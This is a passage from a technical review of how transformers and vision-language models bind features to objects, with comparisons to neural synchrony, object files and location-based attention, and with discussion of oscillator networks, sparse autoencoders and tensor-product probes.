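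If addresses reflected only appearance, identical objects would share an address. The researchers pasted two pixel-for-pixel copies of a zebra onto a natural background, using three zebras and three backgrounds. The two copies had separate addresses in all nine combinations. When one copy moved, its address in DINOv2 shifted by an average of 4.7 patches, while the other copy's shifted by about one patch. Li and colleagues' probe had merged identical cars near the top of the network, but some attention heads there evidently distinguish identical objects.

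To explain how a patch's query picks out a region, Sabri and colleagues averaged the keys at each position over many pictures. Most of the picture content cancels out, and what remains is a pattern tied to position. A quadratic function of row $r$ and column $c$ described 91% of the variation in that pattern. When a query meets keys of this form, its score for each position is

$$F(r,c) = \alpha r + \beta c + \gamma r^2 + \delta c^2 + \epsilon rc$$

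plus a constant that makes no difference to the attention weights. The query sets the five coefficients. The first two tilt attention towards one side of the picture, and the other three can create a peak around one place. The address predicted from these five numbers alone explained 62% of the variation in the actual addresses. The remainder depends on what is in the particular picture, which the averaged keys leave out.

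Changing the five coefficients redirects the head's attention. In 215 photographs of people, the researchers made the smallest change to the query of a patch on person A that would give it the coefficients from a patch on person B. They measured the patch's attention to B minus its attention to A. As a control, they made random changes of the same size that did not affect the coefficients.

| Head in DINOv2 | Before | Coefficients from B | Random change |
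|---|---|---|---|
| Edited head, layer 10 | −0.50 | +0.22 | −0.49 |
| Selected head, layer 11 | −0.36 | −0.25 | −0.36 |
| Selected head, layer 12 | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.28 |

The edited head switched from A to B, and so did the selected heads in six of the other seven models. But later heads in DINOv2 did not switch, possibly because they get their information about the patch from elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows what controls one head's reading, but it does not show that the network as a whole reassigned the patch to another person.

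MAE's results vary widely with the test. It was the weakest model in Li and colleagues' experiment, and the later work on distance found its signal near chance. Yet Tartaglini and Lepori's probe reached 99.0% on MAE's activations for simple blobs, and one of MAE's attention heads scored 0.81 in the matched test, level with the best of the other models. A probe's failure on the residual stream in photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model can't keep objects apart.

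### Spatial IDs in vision-language models

A vision-language model usually passes patch tokens from a vision transformer to a language model, which reads them together with the text. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, asked whether the language model uses something like the binding IDs found when language models process text alone. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one, and asked it to describe the remaining shape.

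At the last token of the caption, the model first represented the missing object's position, which was clearest in layers 19 and 20, and then its colour and shape, which were clearest in layers 23 to 27. Assouel and colleagues call the first representation a position ID because it works as an index for finding the object and contains no information about its features.

They found the heads involved by replacing activations. For a picture of objects A and B with A already in the caption, the right answer is B. They replaced the output of some heads at the last token with the output from a run in which A and B had swapped places. If those heads carry B's features, the answer should still be B. If they carry B's position, the model should look where B was in the swapped picture, which is where A is in the original, and answer with A's colour. Replacing the output of heads in layers 18 to 21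 had the second effect. A second group of heads, mostly in layers 21 to 27, used the position to attend to the object's patches and copy its features.

The next test applies Feng and Steinhardt's ID swap to the keys of image patches. The model was given an image of four objects and had to name the colour of one, given its shape. The researchers used the average difference between the keys at two positions to swap two objects' position IDs without changing the image. Swapping the IDs in layers 21 to 28, where the second group of heads works, redirected the model to the other object's colour with a success score of 93% to 99%. The swap was far less effective in earlier layers.

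Position IDs also help explain why shared features cause errors. The researchers compared pictures of objects that shared colours and shapes with pictures of more distinct objects, and found that sharing features weakened the position IDs. To test whether the weaker IDs caused the errors, they replaced the last token's activations at layer 18 with the average from distinct pictures in which the missing object was in the same place.

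| Arrangement | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, with replaced activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so weak position IDs cause part of the problem. Assouel and colleagues don't know why shared features weaken them. The cause may be an earlier step, in which the model must find the objects in the caption before it can work out which one is missing. It seems to find them by matching their colours and shapes to the picture in layers 5 to 15, so a search for a red square would partly match every red object and every square.

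*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) investigated the source of the IDs and found that information about the objects' order comes mainly from the vision encoder, and that the language model adds a weaker signal. Strengthening these signals corrected binding errors on natural images.

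## Which brain mechanisms have a counterpart in transformer attention

A brain and a transformer could both keep track of which object is red, but do so in completely different ways. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets attention as an approximate way of binding vectors and separating them again, but leaves open how closely this resembles any neural mechanism. To count as a counterpart to a brain mechanism, part of a transformer should do the same job and be similar in how many objects it handles at once, how it fails, whether it uses a tag separate from the features, and what sets and reads that tag.

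| | Synchrony | Location | Object files | Firing-rate enhancement | Conjunction cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Groups an object's features or parts | Joins the features at one place | Tracks an object as it moves and changes | Labels the parts of a selected object | Signals one combination |
| Separate tag? | Yes, spike timing | Yes, position | Yes, the file | Partly, since rates also depend on the stimulus | No |
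| Objects at once | About two to five | One, in Treisman's theory | Several | One | Any that have their own cells |
| What sets it | Visual input or connections between neurons | Where the stimulus is | The object's location at a given time | Attention spreading through the object | Learned connections |
| What reads it | Coincidence detectors | A window of attention | A lookup by location | Later neurons | Later neurons |
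| How it fails | Tags run out or blur | Locations are imprecise or objects overlap | The object's path is lost | Two selected objects merge | A new combination has no cell |
| Closest thing in a transformer | Binding IDs | Position IDs, attention addresses | Attributes that share an ID | Attention weights | Directions for combinations |
| How close | Similar job, different signal | Closest match | Partial | Weak | Little evidence so far |

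The last two rows are inferences, because researchers have studied binding in brains and in transformers separately.

### Binding IDs and synchronous firing

Binding IDs share the most distinctive property of synchrony, which is that the tag is reusable and carries no information about the feature it marks. A model can give the same ID to France in one passage and to a red shape in another, just as two neurons could fire together regardless of which features they respond to.

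A spike time matters only in relation to other spike times, so the groups would stay the same if every neuron fired 5 milliseconds later, whereas an ordering ID such as "second" has a meaning of its own. Oh and Demberg's experiment, which shifted the IDs in queries, in keys or in both, can test this difference, although they did not design it to. Shifting both is like delaying every spike. In Gemma-9B the two shifts largely cancelled out, as they would with timing. In Llama-8B they did not, so its answers seem to depend on more than how the IDs relate to each other.

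Synchrony also does not order the groups. The neurons that fire first in a cycle need not represent the first object, whereas binding IDs mostly follow the order in which objects are mentioned.

The two kinds of tag also have different capacities. According to *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus worried that a brain would need finer timing to represent more propositions, perhaps finer than neurons can manage. A phase is a position within a repeating cycle, so a tag made from one phase is a point on a circle. Twenty equally spaced tags are 18 degrees apart, and neighbouring ones have a dot product of 0.95. If a head scores matches at four times the dot product, as in the earlier example with Alice and France, the correct tag gets only 24% of the attention. With 20 dimensions, all twenty tags could be at right angles to one another, and the correct one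 would get 74%.

Language models' internal representations have thousands of dimensions, but their ordering IDs lie mostly along one or a few directions. That may be why neighbouring items become hard to tell apart in the middle of a long list.

### What sets the tag and what reads it

Shadlen and Movshon objected that synchrony signals a grouping but doesn't explain how the brain works it out. The same objection applies to binding IDs. Order of mention is easy to extract from a text and usually shows what belongs together. But models also match people to countries when a passage gives both names before both countries, so they must do more than number the words in order. It is still unclear how a large language model assigns binding IDs to words.

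Vision transformers avoid one part of the objection. A V1 neuron's receptive field covers too little of the picture to determine which arrow in a heap an edge belongs to, while a patch can receive information from the whole picture in the first layer. The network still has to compute the grouping, but it can use several layers to do so. Later layers read the same residual stream, so the network doesn't have to send the result back to an earlier stage, as the brain would if higher areas imposed synchrony on V1.

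Attention heads offer a better answer to the objection about reading the tag. Shadlen and Movshon pointed out that a cell that detects when "red" and "square" fire together is simply a "red square" cell. Suppose instead that the activations at two tokens are $f_i + b_i$ and $f_j + b_j$, where $f$ is content and $b$ is a binding ID. Leaving out the scaling, a head scores the match as

$$(f_i + b_i)^\top M (f_j + b_j), \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K$$

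If $M$ discards the content, only $b_i^\top M b_j$ remains. With 1,000 names and 1,000 countries, a separate detector for each pair would mean a million detectors, but this head can use the same matrix for every pair. The results from Gemma-9B fit such a head well, while those from Llama-8B fit it only partly.

However, the head only finds the matching word and copies its content. Responding specifically to red squares requires a later component that detects the combination of color and shape. If one token collects the contents of several objects, the binding problem returns at that token, much as Shadlen and Movshon expected it to return at the next stage of processing in the brain.

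Attention also has a counterpart to chance coincidences. The attention formula makes a head's weights always add up to one, so the head takes in information from some tokens even when no tag matches. The model can learn to limit the effect by directing that attention to a token that carries little information.

### Location, object files and firing rates

Selecting objects by location is the brain mechanism with the closest counterpart in transformer attention. In Treisman's theory, attending to a location retrieves the features there. Some vision-language models likewise first find an object's position, then use it to retrieve the object's colour and shape. In vision transformers, attention addresses similarly direct patches of one object to the same region.

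Treisman, however, assumed separate maps for colour and shape, which attention had to join. A patch token already holds the colour and the piece of outline at its position in one vector, so a transformer mainly needs location to tell objects apart and to find them again. Errors in the model also come from other objects with similar features, which weaken the position IDs, whereas Treisman attributed errors to a lack of attention.

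An object file resembles a set of attributes that share a binding ID. Both identify an object without using its name or appearance, and can hold several attributes. But the visual system updates an object file when the object changes, whereas in most language models, later words can't alter the activations at earlier ones. If a passage puts an apple in a box and later replaces it with a pear, the activations at "apple" stay as they were. The model has to store the change at a later token and give that token priority, so its record is spread across several tokens rather than kept in a single file. The experiments on still pictures also don't test the main purpose of an object file, which is to follow a moving object.

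Attention weights are the closest counterpart to firing-rate enhancement, since a larger weight makes a token contribute more. But a neuron that fires faster sends a stronger signal to all the neurons it connects to, and in the curve-tracing experiments the extra activity then spread along the curve. An attention weight applies to one pair of tokens in one head. It selects information for the receiving token without changing the source, so it leaves no label there for later heads to use.

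The case for conjunction cells as a general solution is the weakest. The linear probe's poor result on DINOv2's summary token is evidence against a separate direction for each combination. Transformers may still learn particular combinations when doing so is enough for the task, as CLIP seems to have done with further training.

### Two meanings of attention

In Treisman's theory, attention is a limited resource that selects one place or object at a time and lets the brain identify what is there. A transformer computes attention for every token in every head. A standard vision transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads divides a picture into 196 patches, so it computes about 28,000 sets of attention weights. It can compute all the sets in one layer in parallel.

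Attention is still limited within each head. Each set of weights adds up to one, so a token that attends more to the square must attend less to the circle. But another head can attend to the circle at the same time, so the calculation doesn't limit the network to one object. Processing is serial only from one layer to the next and, in a language model, from one generated word to the next.

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that the name "self-attention" is misleading. A query and a key get a high score when they are similar, and the layer moves each token's vector towards those of the tokens it matches. Over several layers, this should produce groups of similar tokens. They identify this process as a form of relaxation labelling, an older computer-vision method in which neighbouring parts of a picture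 adjust their interpretations until they agree. They add that human attention depends on goals and on feedback from higher brain areas, but vision transformers only pass information forward.

They tested five families of vision transformer on 1,800 pictures with four rows of shapes. Alternate rows differed in one property, such as hue, size or orientation. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are an attention layer's average outputs for the two sets of shapes in one channel, the grouping index is

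$$GI = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}$$

The value was clearly above zero in nearly every layer of every model. In one standard model, it was above 0.2 in every layer and exceeded 0.6 for hue in the first layer.

Mehrani and Tsotsos also tested whether the layers highlight an item that stands out, as human attention does. They used 2,514 grids of 49 shapes, with one odd shape in each grid. They treated each model's attention output as a map of where to look and checked its highest points in turn until they reached the odd shape. For most models, this was no better than looking at random. In photographs of similar objects with one exception, most models gave more weight to the ordinary objects than to the exception.

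The second experiment is good evidence that these layers don't pick out whatever is conspicuous. The grouping index is weaker evidence for grouping, because a channel that responds to red and not to blue would score 1 even if no information had passed between tokens. The argument about goals applies only to networks whose sole input is the picture. A vision-language model also receives a question, and the question's tokens can attend to the object it mentions.

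### Do tokens attend to similar tokens?

An attention head uses different matrices for queries and keys, so the best match for a token need not be similar to it. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two are similar in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*. They tested 16 models on the same set of photographs, each showing several similar objects and one different object. They calculated how much attention a patch on the different object and a patch on one of the similar objects each gave to objects of the same kind, objects of the other kind and the background.

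In most models, early layers attended mainly to the same kind of object, and deeper layers attended more to other objects and the background. This pattern depended on the training task. SimMIM, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, attended more to the same kind of object in later layers, but this difference disappeared after further training to classify pictures.

Pan and colleagues found a similar trend in the models' weights. They used singular value decomposition, which splits the combined query-key matrix into pairs of directions:

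$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_n (x_i \cdot u_n)\,\sigma_n\,(v_n \cdot x_j)$$

In each pair, a token with a large component along $u_n$ attends to tokens with a large component along $v_n$, and $\sigma_n$ sets the strength of the match. Tokens attend to similar tokens when the two directions are the same, and to different ones when the directions are at right angles. The directions were similar in early layers and less similar in deeper ones, though in several models the similarity rose again near the final layer. Pan and colleagues conclude that attention first groups similar tokens and later gathers context.

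Matching tokens by feature similarity can't solve the problem of the red square, because it would group the square with a red triangle elsewhere in the picture at least as readily as it would link the square's colour to its shape. For binding, a head has to match tokens that share an object tag or a location, however different their features are. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) offers a way to look for such heads. It separates each patch's activations into position and content parts before decomposing the query-key matrix, so researchers can see whether a head matches on position or content.

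Newer evidence does support a link between vision transformers and human grouping. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, asked 72 students whether two dots on a photograph were on the same object. They then trained a small network to answer the same question from a vision model's activations at the two dots. The network was right 91.9% of the time with activations from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, compared with 70.6% and 72.2% for similar transformers trained on image labels. DINOv3's activations also best predicted how long people took to answer. Models whose activations were more similar across patches of the same object predicted these times better.

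This doesn't establish that the attention layers do the grouping. A convolutional network, which has no attention layers and combines neighbouring parts of a picture through fixed filters, reached 86.7% after training to imitate DINOv3. *Perceptual Group Tokenizer* (2023) describes an image model built entirely from grouping operations and argues that self-attention could emerge as a special case of them. Attention can therefore group, but Pan and colleagues' results suggest that grouping is only part of what trained heads do.

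### Networks built to synchronise

Some researchers have built the synchrony hypothesis directly into artificial networks. Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics*, gave each unit a complex number, which has a length and an angle. The length indicates how strongly a feature is present, like a firing rate, and the angle is a phase that marks which object the feature belongs to. The phases in the first layer start at random and then follow a version of the Kuramoto model, a standard description of coupled oscillators:

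$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \eta \sum_k (r_{ki} - \epsilon)\,\tanh(a_k)\,\sin(\theta_k - \theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the phase of unit $i$, $a_k$ is the strength of unit $k$, and $\eta$ sets the speed. If unit $k$ is slightly ahead of unit $i$, the sine is positive. A positive coupling $r_{ki} - \epsilon$ then moves unit $i$ forward until their phases match, and a negative one pushes them apart. The network learns $r_{ki}$ for nearby units, while $\epsilon$ pushes all units apart. Inactive units have no influence because $\tanh(0) = 0$.

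Units in later layers read the tag by adding their complex inputs and averaging the length of the sum with the sum of the inputs' lengths. With equal weights, two inputs of strength 1 produce 2 if they are in phase and 1 if they are in opposite phases, so each unit is a coincidence detector. Each unit still has learned weights for particular inputs, so Shadlen and Movshon's objection about conjunction cells applies to it.

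The network, KomplexNet, had to name the handwritten digits in 32-by-32-pixel images. It overtook an equivalent network without phases after five to seven updates. With overlapping digits or added noise, its accuracy was 10% to 15% higher. After training on two digits, it could form a third group of phases for a third digit. A 9 in one image got a different phase from a 9 in another, which is consistent with phase marking the object rather than its identity. Accuracy fell quickly as more digits appeared, but KomplexNet kept an advantage up to about eight digits.

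To learn synchrony, KomplexNet needed masks that showed which pixels belonged to which digit, and a training objective that favored giving each digit its own phase. The results show that synchrony is useful once a network has it, but not that a network would develop it without this supervision.

Alamia, Muzellec and colleagues (2025), in *GASPnet*, combined synchrony with queries and keys. Their small convolutional network has one phase for each location, and the query-key products determine how strongly the phases pull on one another. The phases then control how much activity passes between layers, by a factor of

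$$1 + \alpha\cos(\phi_{i+1} - \phi_i)$$

where $\phi_i$ is a phase in layer $i$. If $\alpha$ is 1, signals double when the phases match and disappear when they are opposite. On clean pictures of two digits, GASPnet did about as well as an ordinary network, with nearly 100% accuracy. It did better when the pictures were noisy or when an overlaid digit was smaller than in training. Alamia and colleagues say that phases address illusory conjunctions, but they measured how often the network named the items correctly, not how often it joined features of different ones. GASPnet also needed masks during training.

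Masks are not essential. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, trained a network called AKOrN without them. Its units are vectors of length one, which turn towards or away from one another over repeated updates:

$$x_i \leftarrow \text{normalise}\left[x_i + \gamma\left(\Omega_i x_i + \text{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(c_i + \sum_j J_{ij}x_j\Big)\right)\right]$$

Here $c_i$ comes from the picture, $J_{ij}$ is the coupling, $\Omega_i$ gives each unit its own rotation, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. The projection keeps only the part of the pull that changes the vector's direction. The coupling can come from convolution or attention, and attention worked better for finding objects.

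On computer-generated scenes with complex textures, AKOrN's grouping of pixels scored 88.5 out of 100, compared with 92.9 for the best model with a separate vector for each object. When the shapes and materials were unfamiliar, AKOrN was ahead, 87.7 to 86.5. It also found objects in photographs better than several standard vision transformers, including the original DINO and MAE.

AKOrN also solved 89.5% of Sudoku puzzles that were harder than its training puzzles, compared with 34.4% for a similar network that repeated ordinary attention. But much of that lead came from choosing the best of 4,096 attempts. With extra updates alone, AKOrN solved 52%.

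Each oscillator in AKOrN is a vector of length one, so it can't indicate whether a feature is present, as Miyato and colleagues acknowledge. In the synchrony hypothesis, a neuron's firing rate indicates this, and the timing of its spikes tags which object the feature belongs to. KomplexNet is therefore closer to the original idea, but AKOrN is the better evidence that synchronising networks can handle natural images.

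### Attention layers made of oscillators

In 2026, several researchers replaced the attention calculation itself with oscillators. Nunley (2026), in *Kuramoto Attention*, represents each token as a set of phases. The layer calculates attention weights with a softmax, as usual, and then uses them as couplings:

$$a_t = \sum_u A_{tu}\,\sin(\theta_u - \theta_t)$$

This pulls token $t$ towards the average phase of the tokens it attends to, although a learned factor can reverse the pull. In language models with 5 million parameters, the layer did slightly better than an ordinary transformer on computer code and about equally well on Wikipedia text. With 1 million parameters, it did slightly worse on both.

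*Selective Synchronization Attention* (Hays, 2026) gives each token natural frequencies as well as phases. Two tokens exchange information only if their frequencies are close enough for the tokens to lock together, so many attention weights are exactly zero. Hays measured the speed and memory use of single blocks and the patterns in untrained blocks, which is little evidence of how well the method works on a task.

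Motivated by energy use, Pasqualetti and Guo (2026) designed an attention layer that physical oscillators could run without computing exponentials, described in *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks*. The layer has a fixed anchor for each position in the text. Each moving oscillator settles at a balance point between the anchors, and the moving oscillators don't affect one another. The layer matched ordinary attention at recognising spoken keywords. It was worse at predicting text, but the gap shrank when the oscillators had more dimensions.

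Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas (2026), in *Everything in its right place*, compare attention to a radio. In their layer, each earlier token is a station whose frequency depends on its age, and the current token is a receiver that tunes in by content and age. If the signal is strong enough, the receiver locks on and its weights add up to one. Otherwise the receiver stays silent and the weights add up to less than one. This gives the layer a "no match" setting, which ordinary attention lacks. In small networks with wide heads, the layer was as accurate as ordinary attention, and it kept working on texts much longer than those it was trained on.

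One of their tasks comes close to testing binding. The network receives key-value pairs and must return the value for a given key, or abstain if the key is missing. But a token's frequency indicates its age, not which pair it belongs to. In this layer, synchrony determines which tokens the receiver reads. This is closer to Fries's idea that timing opens and closes channels of communication than to von der Malsburg's idea that timing marks the parts of an object.

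All these networks synchronise because their designers gave them phases and rules for aligning those phases, neither of which is built into an ordinary transformer. Even in Nunley's design, the update is a Kuramoto step only because the layer averages the phases themselves, whereas an ordinary layer first transforms each token with a learned value matrix. To show that ordinary transformers bind by synchrony, researchers would have to find phases in their activations and shift them to change which attribute goes with which object, as Feng and Steinhardt did with binding IDs.

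### Rotary position encoding as phase

Many language models do contain something that behaves like a phase. Rotary position encoding treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs and rotates each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. If one pair in the query for token $i$ has length $|q|$ and angle $\alpha$, and the matching pair in the key for token $j$ has length $|k|$ and angle $\beta$, its contribution to the score is

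$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\alpha - \beta + \omega(i - j)\big)$$

where $\omega$ is the rotation per token. Nunley describes this rotation as a phase drift that depends on position.

The rotation depends on a word's position, not on the object it describes, so two words about the same object can have different angles. In "The square is red and the circle is blue", "square" is the second word and "red" the fourth. If each word is one token and each token adds 0.1 radians of rotation, their angles differ by 0.2 radians. "Red" and "and" differ by only 0.1 radians, although "and" doesn't describe the square. Replacing "red" with "blue" wouldn't change the angle at the fourth word.

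Position can still help a model infer what belongs together, for example if it learns that the colour usually comes two words after the shape. But the rotation applies only to queries and keys inside an attention layer and isn't added to the residual stream, so later layers don't receive it with the word as they do a binding ID. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that swapping the names' apparent positions made almost no difference to the answers.

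## 2022 to 2026: what lists of feature directions leave out

Binding IDs and position IDs are vectors. The standard way for interpretability researchers to describe vectors inside a network is to define feature directions, such as one for red and one for square, and list the features present in each activation. The list of features present would be the same for the red square and blue circle as for the picture with the colours swapped.

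### Three claims in one hypothesis

The justification for such lists is the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers usually write it as an equation:

$$h = b + \sum_i a_i f_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $b$ is a constant. For any one input, most of the weights $a_i$ are zero.

The equation requires only that activations are sums of directions. People who rely on it often also assume that each direction has its own meaning, so they can label it "red" whatever else is present. They also tend to assume that they can read or change one feature at a time, by measuring its direction or adding more of it.

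The equation can hold even when the other assumptions fail. For example, one of the directions might stand for "belongs to the second pair". It adds to the other directions like any feature, but it gives no information about the input unless another token has the same direction.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

An activation of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model probably distinguishes many more features than that. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied in small networks in 2022. It can work because a space with thousands of dimensions contains a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, and because few features are present at once.

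The features still interfere with one another a little. For two random directions of length one in 4,096 dimensions, the dot product is typically about 1/64. If 100 features are present at full strength, the interference in the reading for any other feature is typically about 10/64, or 0.16, compared with a true reading of 1. If the network has a million possible features, about 700 absent ones will give readings above 0.5 by chance, far more than the 100 that are present.

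A better method looks for the smallest set of features that together explain the activation. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compare the two approaches for the same case of 100 features out of a million. Ignoring constant factors, reading each feature with its own weighted sum requires about 20,000 dimensions, while solving for all of them jointly requires about 920. They conclude that a network can represent features linearly without making them linearly accessible. So even in the simplest setting, assuming that features can be read one at a time is much stronger than assuming that the equation holds.

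Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding the directions. The network has two layers, an encoder and a decoder:

$$\hat a = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, \hat a + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $\hat a$ is longer than the activation, often many times longer. For Pythia-70M, a small language model, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 2,048 entries for activations of 512 numbers. Training minimises

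$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \hat a_i$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activation, and the second rewards using few entries to make it. Each column of $W_d$ is one direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

The autoencoder receives one activation at a time and learns directions that recur across many of them, and nothing in this training refers to objects.

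### How one feature becomes two

Wattenberg and Viégas argued in 2024 that such a method would give misleading results if the network combined its features by anything more than plain addition. Take their scheme in which a token stores a first item $x$ unchanged and a second item $y$ multiplied by a matrix $A$. If $x = \sum_i a_i f_i$ and $y = \sum_i b_i f_i$, the activation is

$$h = x + Ay = \sum_i a_i f_i + \sum_i b_i\,(A f_i)$$

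This is still a sum of directions, but there are twice as many. If $A$ is a random rotation, $Af_{red}$ is nearly at right angles to $f_{red}$. A dictionary trained on many such activations will probably contain $2m$ directions for $m$ features, with no indication that $f_{red}$ and $Af_{red}$ both mean red. Wattenberg and Viégas call these copies "echo" features. A list of three items would produce three copies of each feature, and a tree-shaped structure could produce more.

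*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) offers a possible example. It describes a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 activations from 2,000 sentences in which one person gives something to another. The autoencoder learned features for individual names that responded when the name was the receiver but not when it was the giver. However, the receiver's name was also the next word the model had to produce, so these features could represent that word rather than a role in the sentence.

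Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a stronger sign would be a single matrix that turned many features into their copies. The slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found in Qwen3-32B only partly fit this pattern, because a rotation would have preserved which traits were similar and the slots did not.

### Tensor products

The number of directions grows much faster if the network multiplies features together. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed binding two vectors with a tensor product, which for two vectors is a table of every number in one multiplied by every number in the other. If colour vectors and shape vectors each have two numbers, let red be $(1, 0)$ and blue $(0, 1)$, and let square be $(1, 0)$ and circle $(0, 1)$. The two pictures then become

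$$T_1 = f_{red}f_{square}^\top + f_{blue}f_{circle}^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_2 = f_{blue}f_{square}^\top + f_{red}f_{circle}^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

These tables differ, although the plain sums were the same. Multiplying a table by the vector for square gives the square's colour: $T_1 f_{square} = f_{red}$ and $T_2 f_{square} = f_{blue}$. In Smolensky's terms, shape is the role and colour is the filler.

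A tensor product takes up a lot of space. Two vectors of 1,000 numbers produce a table of a million, so a network would have to squeeze the table back into a vector of ordinary length with some projection $\pi$. The activation would then be

$$h = \pi(xy^\top) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \pi(f_i f_j^\top)$$

If each pair of features has its own direction, a network with $m$ features could have up to $m^2$ of these directions, so 1,000 features could produce a million. A dictionary would also miss many of them, because some combinations are too rare to learn from. Two independent features that each occur in one token out of 1,000 occur together in one out of a million. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", whose two parts might each be common enough to find while the combination is not. They call such missing features "dark matter".

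They see signs of the same multiplication in an early dictionary by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, which had separate features for prepositions in scientific writing and in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions.

Whether real networks use tensor products is less clear. Wattenberg and Viégas cite largely negative results for CLIP. The poor linear probe scores for DINOv2's summary token are also evidence against tensor products in that token, because a projected table, like a conjunction code, has a direction for each combination.

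The evidence from language is more favourable. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with the words as fillers and subject, verb and object as roles. They trained a small encoder to predict a model's activations from a tensor product of the sentence. Its predictions explained more than 90% of the variation in three sentence-embedding models and more than 60% in three language models.

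Zhang and McCoy also derived several standard tools, including linear probes, from the fitted tensor products. Probing for the subject of a sentence is equivalent to multiplying the tensor product by the vector for "subject", and the derived probes performed about as well as trained ones. So a linear probe can succeed even when the activations have a richer structure than a list of feature directions. But every sentence had the same form, and Zhang and McCoy chose the roles by hand.

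### The directions of an Othello board

Wattenberg, Viégas and Andrew Lee later tested the idea on OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes could read the whole board from its activations, using one feature direction for each combination of 64 squares and three states: empty, the current player's piece or the opponent's. That makes 192 directions, but the list doesn't show that "D3 is empty" and "D3 is the opponent's" concern the same square.

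Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced the separate probes with one that computes

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B\, f_c$$

where $r_s$ is a vector for the square, $f_c$ is a vector for the state, and $B$ is a matrix that the probe computes from the activation. It matched the 99% accuracy of the separate probes with 58% as many parameters. Ordinary compression of the 192 directions to about the same size gave only 85%, so the saving came from the division into squares and states.

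The probe's vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board, though the probe had no information about which squares touch. About 60% of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belonged to squares next to it on the board. The differences in row and column between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. That figure fell to 24% when the researchers replaced the model's activations with sums of random vectors for the same boards, so the games account for less than half of the pattern.

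Changing the stored board through either kind of probe gave nearly the same result. The model's next moves were legal on the altered board, with almost no errors. In this case a list of directions is enough to read and control the model, but it doesn't show how the directions are related. Lee and colleagues don't claim that OthelloGPT itself uses separate vectors for squares and states, but they ask whether some of the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models are products of such vectors.

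### Why the best probe can be the wrong lever

Copies also make it harder to control a model. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to each token:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

Suppose $f_{tox}$ is the direction for toxic language. A researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is always a harmless word. Any sign of toxicity at that token comes from the word before it, so the probe learns the direction $Af_{tox}$ and predicts well. The researcher then subtracts $Af_{tox}$ at every token to make the model's output less toxic.

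Removing only the copy may have little effect. Suppose that later layers give the current word's toxicity three times as much weight as the previous word's. If both words are toxic, removing the copy takes away only a quarter of the effect. The best change would be to subtract $c_1 f_{tox} + c_2 Af_{tox}$, with different values for $c_1$ and $c_2$. The researcher would have to find those values by experiment, because they can't be worked out from the dictionary.

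The toxicity example is hypothetical, but several research groups had reported by 2024 that the best direction for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for changing it. Copies could explain this, but a probe can also pick up information that merely accompanies the cause. Bogdan and Lindsey's experiment is a closer match, since a probe could read Alice's height at tokens where changing it hardly affected the answers.

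### A tag that means nothing alone

Binding tags raise a different difficulty. The earlier example with tags of $+1$ and $-1$ also applies when the tags $r$ and $s$ are on separate tokens, which are bound when the tags match. A linear probe that reads both tokens gives the score $\alpha r + \beta s + \gamma$:

| Tag $r$ | Tag $s$ | Bound? | Linear score | Product $rs$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | Yes | $\gamma + \alpha + \beta$ | $+1$ |
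| $-1$ | $-1$ | Yes | $\gamma - \alpha - \beta$ | $+1$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | No | $\gamma + \alpha - \beta$ | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | No | $\gamma - \alpha + \beta$ | $-1$ |

The two bound scores add up to $2\gamma$, and so do the two unbound ones, so no weights can make both bound scores positive and both unbound scores negative. The best linear probe classifies three of the four cases correctly, while the product of the tags classifies all four correctly.

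A sparse autoencoder has less information than the probe because it receives only one of the two tokens. It might learn a feature for "tag $+1$", but a researcher who looked at the inputs that activated the feature would find unrelated words. An attention head can compare the two tokens because it multiplies a query from one by a key from the other.

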